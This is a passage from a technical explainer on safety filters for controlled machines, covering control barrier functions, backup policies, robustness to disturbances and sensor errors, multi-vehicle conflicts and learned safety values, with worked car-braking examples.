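which makes h approach r exponentially and cross zero on the way. It crosses by time t_f if r ≥ (r − h(0))e^(−k·t_f). For the cart, with r = 0.5 metres and a deadline of 3 seconds, k has to be at least 0.37 per second, and the cart has to start back at 0.55 metres per second. If its top speed is only 0.5, the designer can choose r = 1, which lowers the starting speed to 0.46. Below a third of a metre per second no choice works, because the cart can't cover 1 metre in 3 seconds. Li and colleagues give a general test of this kind, which checks that the actuators can meet the condition at every state the system may pass through on its way back.

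In simulation, a robot had to enter a circular region within 6 seconds while avoiding four obstacles. It succeeded from all ten random starting positions and stayed within its speed limits. In a separate run, the older method led the robot into an obstacle. But the simulated robot had no momentum, and the new method covers only constraints whose first derivative contains the action, so it doesn't yet apply to constraints on the position of a car controlled by braking.

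### Which constraint to give up first

When a machine can't satisfy all its constraints, some violations are much worse than others. Suppose a car can avoid a stopped lorry only by crossing the lane marking by 1.5 metres, and staying in the lane would mean clipping the lorry by 0.1 metres. If the designer sets a penalty of 10 per metre for the collision and 1 per metre for leaving the lane, the total penalty is 1 for the collision and 1.5 for the lane departure, so the car clips the lorry. Raising the collision penalty to 100 per metre reverses the decision, but a different gap may need a different penalty.

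Ranking the constraints avoids this. The optimiser first minimises the violation of the most important constraint, then holds that violation fixed while it does the same for each lower-ranked constraint in turn. It considers the nominal action last. Wabersich and Zeilinger's two stages form a two-level ranking, with all the constraints above the nominal action. A longer ranking requires solving more optimisation problems per step, which matters if each one is as slow to solve as those for the racing car.

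Designers often rank constraints implicitly by choosing which ones to relax with a slack variable. Many controllers that combine a barrier condition with a Lyapunov condition relax only the Lyapunov condition, so they sacrifice progress towards the target before safety. Li and colleagues let the robot start outside its target region but never relax the obstacle constraints. In the racing-car test, Didier and Zeilinger relaxed the obstacle constraints but not the requirement that each plan end with the car stopped.

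### When the crash is certain

For the wall, the safety value function V from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability also measures how severe a crash will be. When V is negative, the impact speed under full braking is √(−2aV). At 9.5 metres, where V is −0.5, that gives √5, or 2.2 metres per second. The action that maximises V therefore also minimises the impact speed, so a controller can keep choosing it after a crash becomes unavoidable.

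That agreement depends on the car being able to move only forwards. Suppose the car could also avoid an obstacle by moving 1.5 metres sideways before reaching it, and that its tyres can accelerate it by 5 metres per second squared in any one direction. If it is travelling at 10 metres per second and is 8 metres away, it can't stop in time, but it can swerve clear. From 7 metres away, it can't do either. If it swerves, it moves 1.2 metres sideways and hits the obstacle with the last 28 centimetres of its width, at more than 10 metres per second. If it brakes, it hits the obstacle squarely at 5.5 metres per second.

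A slack that measures overlap favours the swerve, while a penalty on impact speed favours braking. Neither measure determines which crash does less harm, because a glancing blow may deflect the car without stopping it, and the result also depends on what is beside the obstacle. To choose the less harmful crash, the controller needs a model of the collision, including what the car would hit and how fast, and the designer has to decide how to rank a person, another vehicle and a crash barrier. Mitsch and colleagues' version of passive safety avoids part of this problem by requiring the robot to have stopped before any collision. That limits the harm the robot's own motion can do, but the robot must keep enough braking distance before the danger appears.

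## What if the model, the sensors or the other agents differ from what was assumed?

Suppose the car is approaching the wall on a slope that may accelerate it forwards by up to 0.5 metres per second squared. Its brakes still provide a deceleration of 5, but the driver can count on a net deceleration of only 4.5. At 10 metres per second, the car needs up to 11.1 metres to stop instead of 10, so from 10.5 metres away it may already be unable to avoid the wall.

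For a push of up to D, the recoverable states of an approaching car are those with

p ≥ v²/(2(a − D)).

The required distance grows without bound as D approaches the braking limit a. Once D exceeds a, even a parked car slides into the wall, so no state is recoverable.

A policy that works under a wide range of disturbances also works under any narrower range within it, so allowing for more disturbances can shrink the recoverable set but never enlarge it. The same holds for sensor errors and the behaviour of other drivers. Backup policies are sensitive to all three because the filter approves a state by simulating what will happen next.

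### A tube around the prediction

Van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, add an unknown disturbance d to the model:

x' = f(x) + g(x)u + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ξ.

The filter can't simulate a disturbance it doesn't know. It simulates the backup policy without one and surrounds the predicted trajectory with a tube that is certain to contain the real trajectory. A standard result called the Grönwall inequality gives the radius of the tube after τ seconds:

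δ(τ) = (ξ/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1).

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the motion under the backup policy, which limits how quickly two nearby trajectories can separate. The filter then requires a margin at every future moment,

h(φ(τ, x)) ≥ L_h δ(τ),

where L_h is the most that h can change per unit of distance. If the prediction has this margin, h is still at least zero at every point within δ(τ) of it. A similar margin keeps the endpoint in the terminal set. The quadratic program also subtracts a term for the disturbance acting at the present moment. The extra terms add almost nothing to the computing time, because a backup CBF calculates most of their ingredients anyway.

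The tube can make a longer horizon harmful. For the car on the slope, L is 1 and ξ is 0.5. The terminal set contains states in which the car is standing still or moving away, so the predicted car must be moving away at δ(T) or faster when the simulation ends. The highest approach speed that the filter can certify is therefore 5T − δ(T). The table compares this speed with the one certified using an exact tube, which uses the fact that the slope can change the car's speed by at most 0.5 metres per second each second.

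| Horizon | Top speed with the general tube | Top speed with the exact tube |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4.1 m/s | 4.5 m/s |
| 2 s | 6.8 m/s | 9.0 m/s |
| 3 s | 5.5 m/s | 13.5 m/s |
| 4 s | none | 18.0 m/s |

With the general tube, the highest speed that can be certified is about 7 metres per second, at a horizon of 2.3 seconds. A car approaching at 10 metres per second cannot be certified with any horizon, even a kilometre from the wall. The brakes are strong enough to stop it, so this limit comes entirely from the crude bound.

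Van Wijk and colleagues found the same pattern for an object that could accelerate at up to 1 unit under a disturbance of up to 0.08. The certified set grew with the horizon only up to a point. However, their example doesn't meet the theorem's requirement that the terminal set be forward invariant under every permitted disturbance. The disturbance pushes the object's position directly as well as its speed, so it can carry an object resting exactly on the boundary out of the safe set before the brakes have any effect. A disturbance that acts only on the acceleration doesn't cause this problem.

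If the backup policy is contracting, meaning that it pulls neighbouring trajectories together at some rate c, the tube's radius is (ξ/c)(1 − e^(−cτ)), which never exceeds ξ/c. A controller that slows a spinning spacecraft in proportion to its rotation rate is contracting, but full braking in a car isn't, because two cars that brake equally hard keep the same difference in speed.

Van Wijk and colleagues simulated such a spacecraft with a rotation limit of 1 radian per second and disturbances of up to 0.1 radians per second squared. The spacecraft exceeded the limit several times with a standard backup CBF but stayed below it with the robust version.

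The robust quadratic program can still become infeasible, because nobody has proved that the set defined by the tube is controlled invariant. If it does, the filter can apply the backup policy until the program has a solution again, because the tube lies inside a larger set in which that policy keeps the real spacecraft safe.

### Measuring the disturbance

A filter that always prepares for the worst slope brakes too early on level ground. It could instead compare the car's measured motion with the model's prediction and work out how steep the slope is. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, build this into a backup CBF. They need a limit δ_d on the size of the disturbance and a limit δ_v on how fast it can change. For a simple estimator with gain λ, the error after t seconds is at most

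ē(t) = e^(−λt)δ_d + (δ_v/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)).

The filter simulates the backup policy with the current disturbance estimate held constant. The real disturbance τ seconds ahead can differ from that estimate by at most ē(t) + δ_v τ, so the tube widens along each prediction, but the whole tube narrows as the estimate improves.

Suppose a constant slope adds 0.5 metres per second squared to the car's braking. The car then needs only 9.1 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but the filter must initially require 11.1 metres. With λ = 1 per second, the estimate of the slope's contribution reaches 0.475 after 3 seconds, and the error bound falls to 0.025. The filter can then assume a contribution of at least 0.45, so an exact tube would require about 9.17 metres. If the slope is the worst one allowed, measuring it doesn't reduce the required distance, because the car does need 11.1 metres.

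The estimate never becomes exact if the disturbance keeps changing. With δ_v = 0.1 and λ = 1, the error bound levels off at 0.1. A larger λ lowers that level. However, the method assumes perfect state measurements, and if they were noisy, a fast estimator would react to the noise.

Van Wijk and colleagues again simulated an object with a maximum acceleration of 1, subject to disturbances of up to 0.08. The object left the safe set under the standard backup CBF but stayed inside under both robust versions. Of these two, the one with an estimator allowed higher speeds.

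They also simulated a quadrotor that had lost contact with its operator, so its nominal command was zero thrust. The backup policy levelled the quadrotor and applied full thrust, and the filter kept it above its minimum altitude despite an unknown wind. For a model with n variables, the method must integrate n + 2n² equations instead of n + n², which is 78 instead of 42 for this six-variable model.

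### Unknown mass

If a drone is heavier than its model, the error depends on the action. The same thrust produces less acceleration, so the prediction gets worse the more thrust the backup policy uses. Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, describe such errors with constant unknown parameters, each within a known range. An estimator supplies a value for each parameter and a bound ρᵢ on its error. The barrier condition then has the form

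A(u) − |c₁(u)|ρ₁ − |c₂(u)|ρ₂ − … ≥ 0,

where A(u) is the condition's margin under the estimated model and cᵢ(u) is how strongly an error in parameter i affects it. All of these terms are linear in u apart from the absolute values, which a standard reformulation with extra variables removes. The result is still a quadratic program.

In one example of such an estimator, the error bounds shrink at the rate

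ρᵢ' = −γᵢχ²ρᵢ,

where γᵢ is a gain and χ measures how much the recorded motion reveals about the parameters. The bounds never grow, but they stop shrinking when χ is zero. A drone in a steady hover, for example, reveals only that its thrust balances its weight. That doesn't distinguish a larger mass from slightly stronger gravity. A filter may therefore have to remain cautious until the drone has moved around enough.

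Daş and colleagues simulated a quadrotor that was about 59 per cent heavier than the mass in its control model, so each unit of thrust produced only 63 per cent of the predicted acceleration. The quadrotor had to place a payload near a wall without tilting too far or flying too low. With a standard backup CBF, the filter intervened late and the quadrotor dropped below its minimum altitude. The adaptive version stayed within all the limits while estimating six unknown parameters.

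Even though the drone learns its mass in flight, the theorem requires a backup policy that keeps it in the terminal set for every combination of parameters in the original ranges. In this example, full thrust has to support the heaviest drone in the range at the greatest tilt that the terminal set allows. If it can't, the designer has no valid terminal set. As with the two earlier methods, the quadratic program may also become infeasible, and the backup policy then takes over.

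### When no action suits every possible state

For the car and the wall, sensor errors only mean that the driver must brake earlier, because full braking is the right response for every state that fits the measurements. The car might be up to half a metre closer and half a metre per second faster than measured. At a measured 10 metres per second, the filter should therefore require a measured distance of 10.5²/10 + 0.5 ≈ 11.5 metres.

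Suppose the earlier obstacle, which the car can avoid by moving 1.5 metres sideways, has a gap on only one side and the camera can't tell which. From 8 metres away, the car can no longer stop in time, but it could swerve clear if the driver knew which way to go. Both possible states are recoverable, but no single action is safe in both. The driver must therefore either brake at least 10 metres away or be sure that the camera will identify the gap before the last chance to swerve, at about 7.7 metres.

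Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, study this problem for controllers with unlimited actuators. One of their examples is the system x' = x + u with the safe set from −1 to 1. The sensor reports x to within d. With h = 1 − x² and α(h) = γh, the barrier condition is

−2x(x + u) ≥ −γ(1 − x²).

If the estimate is zero, x might be d or −d, and the two states push u in opposite directions. Working through the condition shows that a common action exists at every estimate exactly when

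d ≤ √(γ/(γ + 2)).

The largest tolerable error is 0.58 with γ = 1, the paper's value, and 0.82 with γ = 4. Errors between those values cause only what Lin and colleagues call representational infeasibility, which a different gain can repair. Once d reaches 1, an estimate of zero means the true state could be at either end of the safe set. One end requires u ≤ −1 and the other u ≥ 1, and no input satisfies both, whatever the gain.

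Another of their examples shows how a controller can drift into such a conflict. The system is

x₁' = x₂,  x₂' = −x₁ − x₂ + u,

and it has to stay outside an ellipse around the origin, where h = x₁² + x₂² − x₁x₂/2 − 1. Each coordinate of the estimate may be off by 0.5. The action affects h through the factor

b = 2x₂ − x₁/2.

A larger u makes h rise where b is positive and fall where b is negative. Suppose the estimate is (1.1, 0.25). The barrier condition with α(h) = h requires u to be at least 0.60 if the true state is (0.9, 0.75), but at most 0.27 if the true state is (0.95, −0.25).

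Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a controller that, whenever it could, chose an action that was safe for every state consistent with its estimate. From several starting points, it still reached estimates for which no such action existed. A controller can satisfy the barrier condition at every step so far and still lose the information it needs to satisfy it at the next step, much as the coasting car loses the distance it needs to stop.

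They keep the sign of b certain by adding a second barrier function, h₂ = b − ε, which holds b at or above a small positive number ε. The action always raises b at the same rate, so any sufficiently large u satisfies both barrier conditions. If the system starts where b is negative, a mirrored construction works. With ε = 0.1, the simulated system avoided both the ellipse and the states without a common action.

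The construction has two drawbacks. The system can never cross the line b = 0, so it can't travel all the way around the ellipse. And the formula for a safe action divides by ε, so it may give very large actions near the line. A machine with limited actuators might be unable to deliver them, so the guarantee for such a machine needs something like a backup policy.

### A backup policy that relies on estimates

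*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) addresses systems with both limited actuators and imperfect measurements. The filter doesn't know exactly where the backup trajectory starts, so the tube around it has some width from the beginning. The backup policy also chooses its actions from the estimated state, so estimation errors affect the system's motion.

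In the simpler of their two versions, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current estimate and ignores all future measurements. For a linear system x' = Ax + Bu, if the current error is at most δ_x, the predicted and true states after τ seconds differ by at most

δ_x‖e^(Aτ)‖.

For the car, errors of half a metre in position and half a metre per second in speed grow to a position error of at most 1.5 metres after 2 seconds. If the whole tube stays in the safe set and ends in the terminal set, the machine can safely reach the terminal set by carrying out the simulated actions without new measurements. The second version accounts for corrections based on new measurements, so it can give a narrower tube when the backup policy is contracting.

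Once the machine is in the terminal set, the backup policy has to keep it there using estimates alone. Van Wijk and colleagues treat the effect of the estimation error as a disturbance of size at most

L_b‖g(x)‖ē,

where ē is the largest estimation error in the terminal set and L_b measures how sharply the backup action changes with the state. A more aggressive backup policy pushes back harder against disturbances, but it also turns sensor errors into larger ones.

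Under these assumptions, van Wijk and colleagues prove that a safe admissible action always exists as long as the estimate is in the certified set. They tested this on a simulated spacecraft that had to rotate at no more than 0.1 radians per second, with an initial estimation error of up to 0.02. The spacecraft exceeded the limit under a standard backup CBF that treated the estimate as the true state, but stayed below it under the new one.

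The result depends on the error bound being correct. The spacecraft example assumes that the bound shrinks exponentially. A second simulation, of an object moving along a line, leaves out some small terms that the theorem includes, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover its controller, although the object stayed safe.

### Cameras and stuck states

A neural network that estimates position from camera images usually has no guaranteed error bound. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical bound instead. Its method, conformal prediction, uses labelled test images to replace the network's single estimate with a set of possible states. On new images of the same kind, the set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent.

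A shield is a safety filter that lists the permitted actions in each state. This shield permits an action if some policy can then keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps at or below a limit λ. When the network returns several possible states, the shield permits only actions it would permit in all of them. For the car 8 metres from the obstacle, it would permit only a left swerve in one possible state and only a right swerve in the other, so it would permit no action.

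Scarbro and colleagues call a state stuck if the shield permits no action there, which can happen even with perfect perception. In the grid version of the car example, suppose the shield checks one step beyond the next state and allows no risk. From distance 5 and speed 3, it permits braking, because the car moves to distance 2 with speed 2 and can survive another step. But every action from there takes the car to distance 0 while it is still moving, so the shield permits none, and the car is both stuck and lost before it has crashed.

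A shield can also find no action it can allow even though the system could still be kept safe, for example when blurred images make the set of possible states too large. Older shields avoid this by comparing each action with the safest one available, so at least one always passes. Scarbro and colleagues point out that the safest action may still be very dangerous. They prefer a fixed limit on the risk and suggest that a system with no allowed action should stop operating or return control to a person. This helps only if stopping is safe or the person has time to react.

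For perfect perception, they prove that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n′ steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)^n′.

The proof assumes that the system starts safely and never gets stuck. The bound is also weak over long periods. With λ = 0.01, it still allows a 63 per cent chance of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps.

Errors in perception also accumulate. If each image had an independent 95 per cent chance of producing a correct set, the chance of 100 correct sets in a row would be about 0.6 per cent. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since consecutive images look alike. In a case study of aircraft taxiing by camera, unsafe states were less likely with the new shield than with one that assumed perfect perception.

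### Hidden obstacles and false measurements

Something may also be hidden from every sensor. A driver who can see 20 metres of road can travel at up to 14.1 metres per second and still stop within that distance. If a person might run towards the car at 2 metres per second from just out of sight, the limit falls to 12.3 metres per second. This lower limit ensures only that the car has stopped by the time the person reaches it.

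Ordinary sensor errors occur regardless of how much damage they would do, but an attacker can choose the most damaging false measurements. If an attacker adds 2 metres to the measured distance to a wall, a filter that brakes at the last moment will brake at 8 metres instead of 10, and the car will hit the wall at 4.5 metres per second. Replacing the nominal policy doesn't help, because the filter and the backup policy use the same false measurement. If an independent check, such as counting wheel rotations, would reveal any falsification larger than e metres, the filter can add e metres to the required distance. A car that is known to be parked can stay parked, so some states remain recoverable however large e is.

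For an unstable system, false measurements can make almost every state unrecoverable. Consider x' = x + u again, with the safe set from −1 to 1 and unlimited actions. Suppose the system could start in either of two states 0.02 apart, and the attacker always reports the point midway between them. The controller receives the same measurements in both cases, so it takes the same actions. Whatever those actions are, the difference between the two states grows as e^t. After about 4.6 seconds, it exceeds 2, the width of the safe set, so in at least one case the system has left the set.

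Until then, the false measurement is never off by more than 1. An attacker who can falsify measurements by that much without detection can therefore defeat any controller that isn't given the exact starting state. The designer needs another sensor that the attacker can't reach, since stronger actuators don't help.

### Two cars in one lane

Suppose two cars meet head-on in a single lane, each travelling at 10 metres per second and able to brake at 5 metres per second squared. Each needs 10 metres to stop, so a gap of 20 metres is enough if both brake at once. If the other driver never brakes, stopping only delays the collision, however large the gap. The first car can then avoid a collision only by reversing at 10 metres per second along a clear road, and it needs a gap of 40 metres to stop and match the other car's speed.

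| What the other driver does | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Brakes fully at once | 20 m |
| Brakes fully after 1 second | 30 m |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² at once | 35 m |
| Accelerates at 2 m/s² for 1 second, then brakes fully | 35.4 m |
| Never brakes | no gap is enough |

In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the designer expresses these assumptions through how the calculation treats the other driver's action w. If the other driver is treated as an adversary, the calculation maximizes over the controller's action u and minimizes over every possible w. If the driver is treated as a cooperator, it maximizes over both. A middle option is to minimize only over the actions that the driver's duties permit. Of the three recoverable sets, the adversarial one is the smallest and the cooperative one the largest.

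A controller that treats oncoming drivers as adversaries could hardly move on a two-way road, since any of them might swerve into its lane. A controller that assumes they will cooperate can move freely, but it relies on them to make the best possible choice.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, takes the middle course. It specifies how far apart vehicles should stay and how each must respond when they get too close. Each driver has a response time r, may accelerate at up to A during that time, and must then brake at b or more. For two cars meeting head-on, each car travelling at speed s needs

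(s + s₁)r/2 + s₁²/(2b), with s₁ = s + Ar,

and the safe gap is the sum of the two distances. With a response time of half a second, A = 2 and b = 5, each car in the example needs 17.35 metres, for a total of 34.7. RSS lets a car in its correct lane brake more gently than one that has strayed into it.

If every driver meets these duties and the assumed values are right, the cars don't collide. RSS can't prevent a crash caused by a driver who ignores the duties or whose brakes deliver less than b on ice, though it helps establish who was at fault.

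### Safe separately, unsafe together

Suppose the two cars are now 21 metres apart and each controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. The first car can safely coast for one more step if the second brakes immediately. The first car then travels 11 metres before stopping and the second travels 10, which together equal the gap. The same reasoning applies to the second car. But if both cars coast, the gap shrinks to 19 metres and a collision becomes unavoidable. Even if both then brake fully, each is still moving at 2.2 metres per second when they collide. Each controller's choice to coast was safe under its assumption that the other car would brake immediately, but made the other controller's assumption false.

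The cars could avoid this without communicating by agreeing that each may use only half the gap. Each then has 10.5 metres, so neither may coast, and both stop with a metre left between them. A fixed division can waste more than that metre when the cars differ. Suppose a barrier condition requires the two cars to reduce their closing speed by 8 metres per second squared in total, and their brakes can deliver at most 5 and 3. The joint problem is just feasible, but with equal shares of 4, the second car's problem is infeasible.

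Conflicts also arise when one controller takes responsibility for everything around it. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 12 metres from a wall. Another car follows 5 metres behind at the same speed, but its brakes deliver only 2.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20 metres to stop. The front car has to stop within 12 metres to avoid the wall and take at least 15 metres to avoid being hit from behind, so it can meet only one of these requirements.

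RSS makes the rear car responsible for keeping a safe distance. The rear car should have allowed for the front car's hardest possible braking, which would stop the front car in 10 metres. Ignoring response times, it should have stayed at least 10 metres back. The front car could then brake as hard as it needed to for the wall. Assigning each constraint to one driver in advance removes the conflict, but only if that driver meets the duty before the danger appears.

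### Backup plans that fit together

A backup policy can fail in the same way when several vehicles each have one. For example, two cars may be driving side by side in the outer lanes of a three-lane road, with the middle lane empty. Each car's backup policy moves it into the middle lane, and each filter's simulation assumes that the other car stays in its lane, so both backups pass. If debris ahead then triggers both at once, the cars collide in the middle lane.

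Decentralised contingency planning prevents this by having the vehicles share their fallbacks. Each vehicle is always committed to a plan that ends somewhere it can safely stay, and its neighbours know that plan. A basic version works as follows:

1. All vehicles start with plans that don't conflict, for example because they are parked apart.
2. One vehicle proposes a new plan, including its fallback, and checks it against its neighbours' committed plans.
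3. If nothing conflicts, the vehicle commits to the new plan and tells its neighbours. Otherwise, it keeps its old plan.
4. Another vehicle takes its turn.

Only one vehicle in a neighbourhood changes its plan at a time, and its new plan is compatible with all the others. Plans that are compatible at the start therefore stay compatible, so every vehicle always has a fallback that works even if all the others carry out theirs. No central computer has to plan for everyone, and vehicles too far apart to conflict can update their plans at the same time.

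It is essential that the agents take turns checking their plans. In the head-on example, each car's committed plan reserves the 10 metres it needs to stop, which leaves one of the 21 metres unclaimed. If the first car claims that metre, the second car's request conflicts with the first car's new plan, so the second car brakes. If both cars checked against each other's old plans at the same time, both requests would pass and the cars would crash.

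A lost message needn't be dangerous if a vehicle waits for confirmation before it changes its plan, because the old plan remains safe. However, the vehicle may have to begin its fallback while it waits. Vehicles also have to follow their plans accurately, so each plan needs a margin for disturbances and sensor errors, like the tube around a backup trajectory.

The method protects vehicles only from others that take part. A pedestrian or an ordinary driver has no committed plan to check, so the designer again has to decide how much cooperation to expect. Compatible fallbacks also do not ensure progress. Two robots that stop facing each other in a narrow corridor can stay there safely forever, but neither can reach its goal until one backs out.

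## Can recoverability and backup policies be learned?

Engineers designed most of the backup policies and terminal sets described so far by hand, and many of the sets are small. Computing the whole viability kernel on a grid isn't practical for machines with many state variables. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) adds that hand-made barrier functions require detailed knowledge of the machine and often make it overly cautious. A computer can instead estimate from experience which states are recoverable and what to do in them. These estimates can cover far more complicated machines, but they can also be wrong.

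### Learning without breaking the machine

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) pointed out that standard exploration methods assume ergodicity, meaning that some policy can get from any state to any other. Most physical systems would break before they explored much, and a broken robot can't return to its earlier states. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm therefore explores only with policies that preserve the ability to return. They tested it on several problems, including a simulated exploration of Martian terrain.

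*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gave similar guarantees with less computation. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The method starts from a set of places known to be safe and adds new ones only where the model's predictions are certain enough. The paper tested it on a rover exploring an unknown map.

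Being able to return is a stricter requirement than recoverability. A rover that can sit undamaged at the bottom of a crater forever is in a recoverable state, even if it can't get back to the rim. Recovery RL, a method from 2021, drops the requirement to return. It trains one policy for the task and another for recovery, and the recovery policy takes over when a learned estimate of the risk of a violation gets too high.

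### Training a safety value

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time. A sum is a poor measure of safety, because a comfortable margin at most steps doesn't make up for one collision. The safety value function V uses the lowest margin on the best trajectory instead. For a machine that moves in steps, it satisfies

V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of V(x⁺) },

where x⁺ is the next state. A learning algorithm starts with a neural network's guess for V, collects transitions from x to x⁺, and repeatedly moves the guess for V(x) towards the right-hand side.

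Tayal and colleagues explain that this equation also has useless solutions. If the network outputs −100 for every state, and h is never that low, then both sides equal −100 and training stops with every state classified as lost. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ·min{ h(x), max over u of V(x⁺) }.

This version has only one solution, and each full round of exact updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

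The discount makes the values too optimistic because it gives some weight to the present margin. In the grid version of the car example, a car at distance 5 with speed 3 is lost, and its exact value is −1. Its discounted value is −0.90 with γ = 0.99 but 0.81 with γ = 0.8, so a filter using the second value would treat the car as recoverable.

Once training has finished, V also provides a backup policy, which is to take the action that leads to the highest value.

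A simpler method is to label each action by whether it causes a violation at the next step, then train a monitor to predict the labels. Even a perfect monitor would only reproduce the next-position check. The car at distance 5 with speed 3 crashes on its third move, so the monitor gives no warning on the first two, even though the crash was already unavoidable before the first.

Learning V by trial and error requires a simulator or a machine that can survive mistakes. Tayal and colleagues use recorded data instead. A recording shows only the actions that someone took, so the algorithm can't evaluate the maximum over all actions. Without the maximum, V measures how safe the recorded driver was, so V is too low wherever a better driver could have recovered. Their method gives extra weight to the recorded actions that turned out best and never evaluates actions that aren't in the data. Their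 safety theorem assumes that learning introduces no errors.

### A barrier in the reward

Designers can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the policy violates a barrier condition, without changing the learning algorithm. Kim tested this on a simulated robot moving through a crowd, training one policy with an ordinary reward and another with an added barrier penalty. Kim then ran each policy with and without a CBF-QP that corrected its actions, using 500 episodes per combination at each crowd size. The table gives the results with 20 moving obstacles.

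| Reward during training | CBF-QP during operation | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 80.6% | 19.4% |
| With barrier penalty | no | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary | yes | 89.2% | 10.8% |
| With barrier penalty | yes | 90.2% | 9.8% |

The filter accounts for most of the improvement. Adding it to the ordinary policy reduced collisions from 97 to 54. With the filter in place, the barrier penalty prevented only 5 more, which could easily be chance. Even the penalty's larger effect without the filter, a drop from 97 to 78, would occur about one time in nine if the two policies were equally safe and the episodes independent.

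The penalty discourages unsafe actions but leaves them available, so the policy can still choose one when the reward for the task is high enough. The robot had no momentum, which usually makes a robot easy to keep safe. Kim suggests that the collisions that still occur with the filter on come from conflicting barrier conditions and from the tenth of a second between decisions.

### Learned dynamics with a known backup

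In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn the system's dynamics with Gaussian processes but use a backup policy and terminal set designed in advance. Their filter is a form of model predictive shielding. Because Gaussian processes estimate the uncertainty of their predictions, the filter can predict a series of ellipsoids that should contain the real state with a chosen probability. It allows the nominal action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the terminal set.

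The designer chooses how much risk of a failed recovery to accept at each step, and the risks add up. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 per step, a run of 1,000 steps has at least a 90 per cent chance of staying safe. This bound holds only if the backup policy keeps the machine in the terminal set despite every permitted disturbance. The Gaussian processes' uncertainty estimates must also be accurate, and the real distribution of future states must be close to the bell-shaped one the calculation uses.

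The nominal policy is trained inside the learned model, where its mistakes do no damage. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and steering around obstacles, with five training runs each. At the end of training, the shielded policies had no violations in any task. Of two standard methods that limit violations only on average, one still had violations in eight tasks and the other in nine.

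Violations still occurred early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data. In some tasks the shield also greatly reduced performance. When the cart had to keep the pole upright and move at a target speed, the shielded policy earned an average return of 31. The two standard methods earned 152 and 171, but had violations in 2 and 19 per cent of cases respectively.

The hardest test was a one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables. The robot never fell, but the shield overrode the learned policy at every step, so the robot earned the full reward for staying upright and nothing for moving forwards. Goodall and Belardinelli blame the limited backup controller and the small terminal set. They designed that controller by linearising the simulator's dynamics, which a designer couldn't do for a machine with unknown dynamics.

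### Learning the filter too

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter that needs no backup policy or terminal set and starts with a definition of failure and a batch of recorded data. Several neural networks learn to predict the machine's motion, and strong disagreement among them shows that a region is unfamiliar. The filter trains entirely inside this learned model and learns to avoid unfamiliar regions as well as failures.

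For each state, the filter learns a boundary that separates permitted actions from forbidden ones. The machine takes the permitted action closest to the nominal one, much as with a CBF-QP. During training, the filter receives a reward of 1 for every step in the safe, familiar region, a large penalty for leaving it, and a small penalty for forbidding more actions than necessary. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of a state lies between −100 and 100. If the learned value is exact and equals 90 at some state, the expected time to failure in the model is at least 298 steps.

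Once the filter passes a test in the model, the real machine uses it to collect more data. The familiar region then grows, and the filter trained in the next round can permit more actions.

Eisele and colleagues tested this on two simulated machines, with ten training runs each. A cart with an upright pole had to reach a point 4.1 metres along a track that ended at 4.8 metres. A two-legged walker with 17 state variables had to keep its height and tilt within limits. Once the walker is in the air, no action can stop it from rising past the height limit, so the filter has to act before it takes off.

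The method had at least a hundred times fewer failures than three other learning methods, and the cart never failed more than once in a training run. But these counts exclude failures during the initial data collection, which took 30,000 steps with the cart and 4 million with the walker, all without safety constraints. The walker's initial data was equivalent to 100 rounds of the later, filtered collection. The comparison is still fair because the methods that couldn't use recorded data practised for the same number of steps before counting began. But a real walker would have had to survive those 4 million steps, unless its designers already had suitable data from another source.

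### Repairing a trained controller

A learned controller may work well and still fail a safety proof. Retraining can fix one fault and introduce another. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, instead change individual decisions. Their method applies to controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. It works as follows:

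1. Calculate, step by step, boxes that contain every state the machine could reach, until some box can't be shown to be safe.
2. In that box, search for another action that allows the machine to continue safely.
3. If there is none, go back one step and search for a safe continuation that is one step longer.
4. Combine all the changes into a single controller and resume the verification.

The car coasting towards the wall at 10 metres per second runs out of safe actions at half a metre. The search has to go back four steps, to 4.5 metres, before full braking keeps the car off the wall for the required time. Braking from 4.5 metres only delays the crash, so the next verification also fails, and further repairs have to move the braking earlier until it starts at 10.5 metres.

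The procedure avoids much of this repetition by recording states it has already shown to be lost in a losing set. Later searches treat those states like collisions. In Kresse and colleagues' tests on five learned cruise controllers, verification and repair took an average of 163 seconds without a losing set, 29 seconds when the procedure built the set as it went, and 3 seconds when it started with the exact set.

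All five repaired controllers were proven never to hit the vehicle ahead in the model, from any starting state considered. Their average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. Like the repair procedure, one fine-tuning method can work without a losing set, but it produced no controller that was completely safe even in testing.

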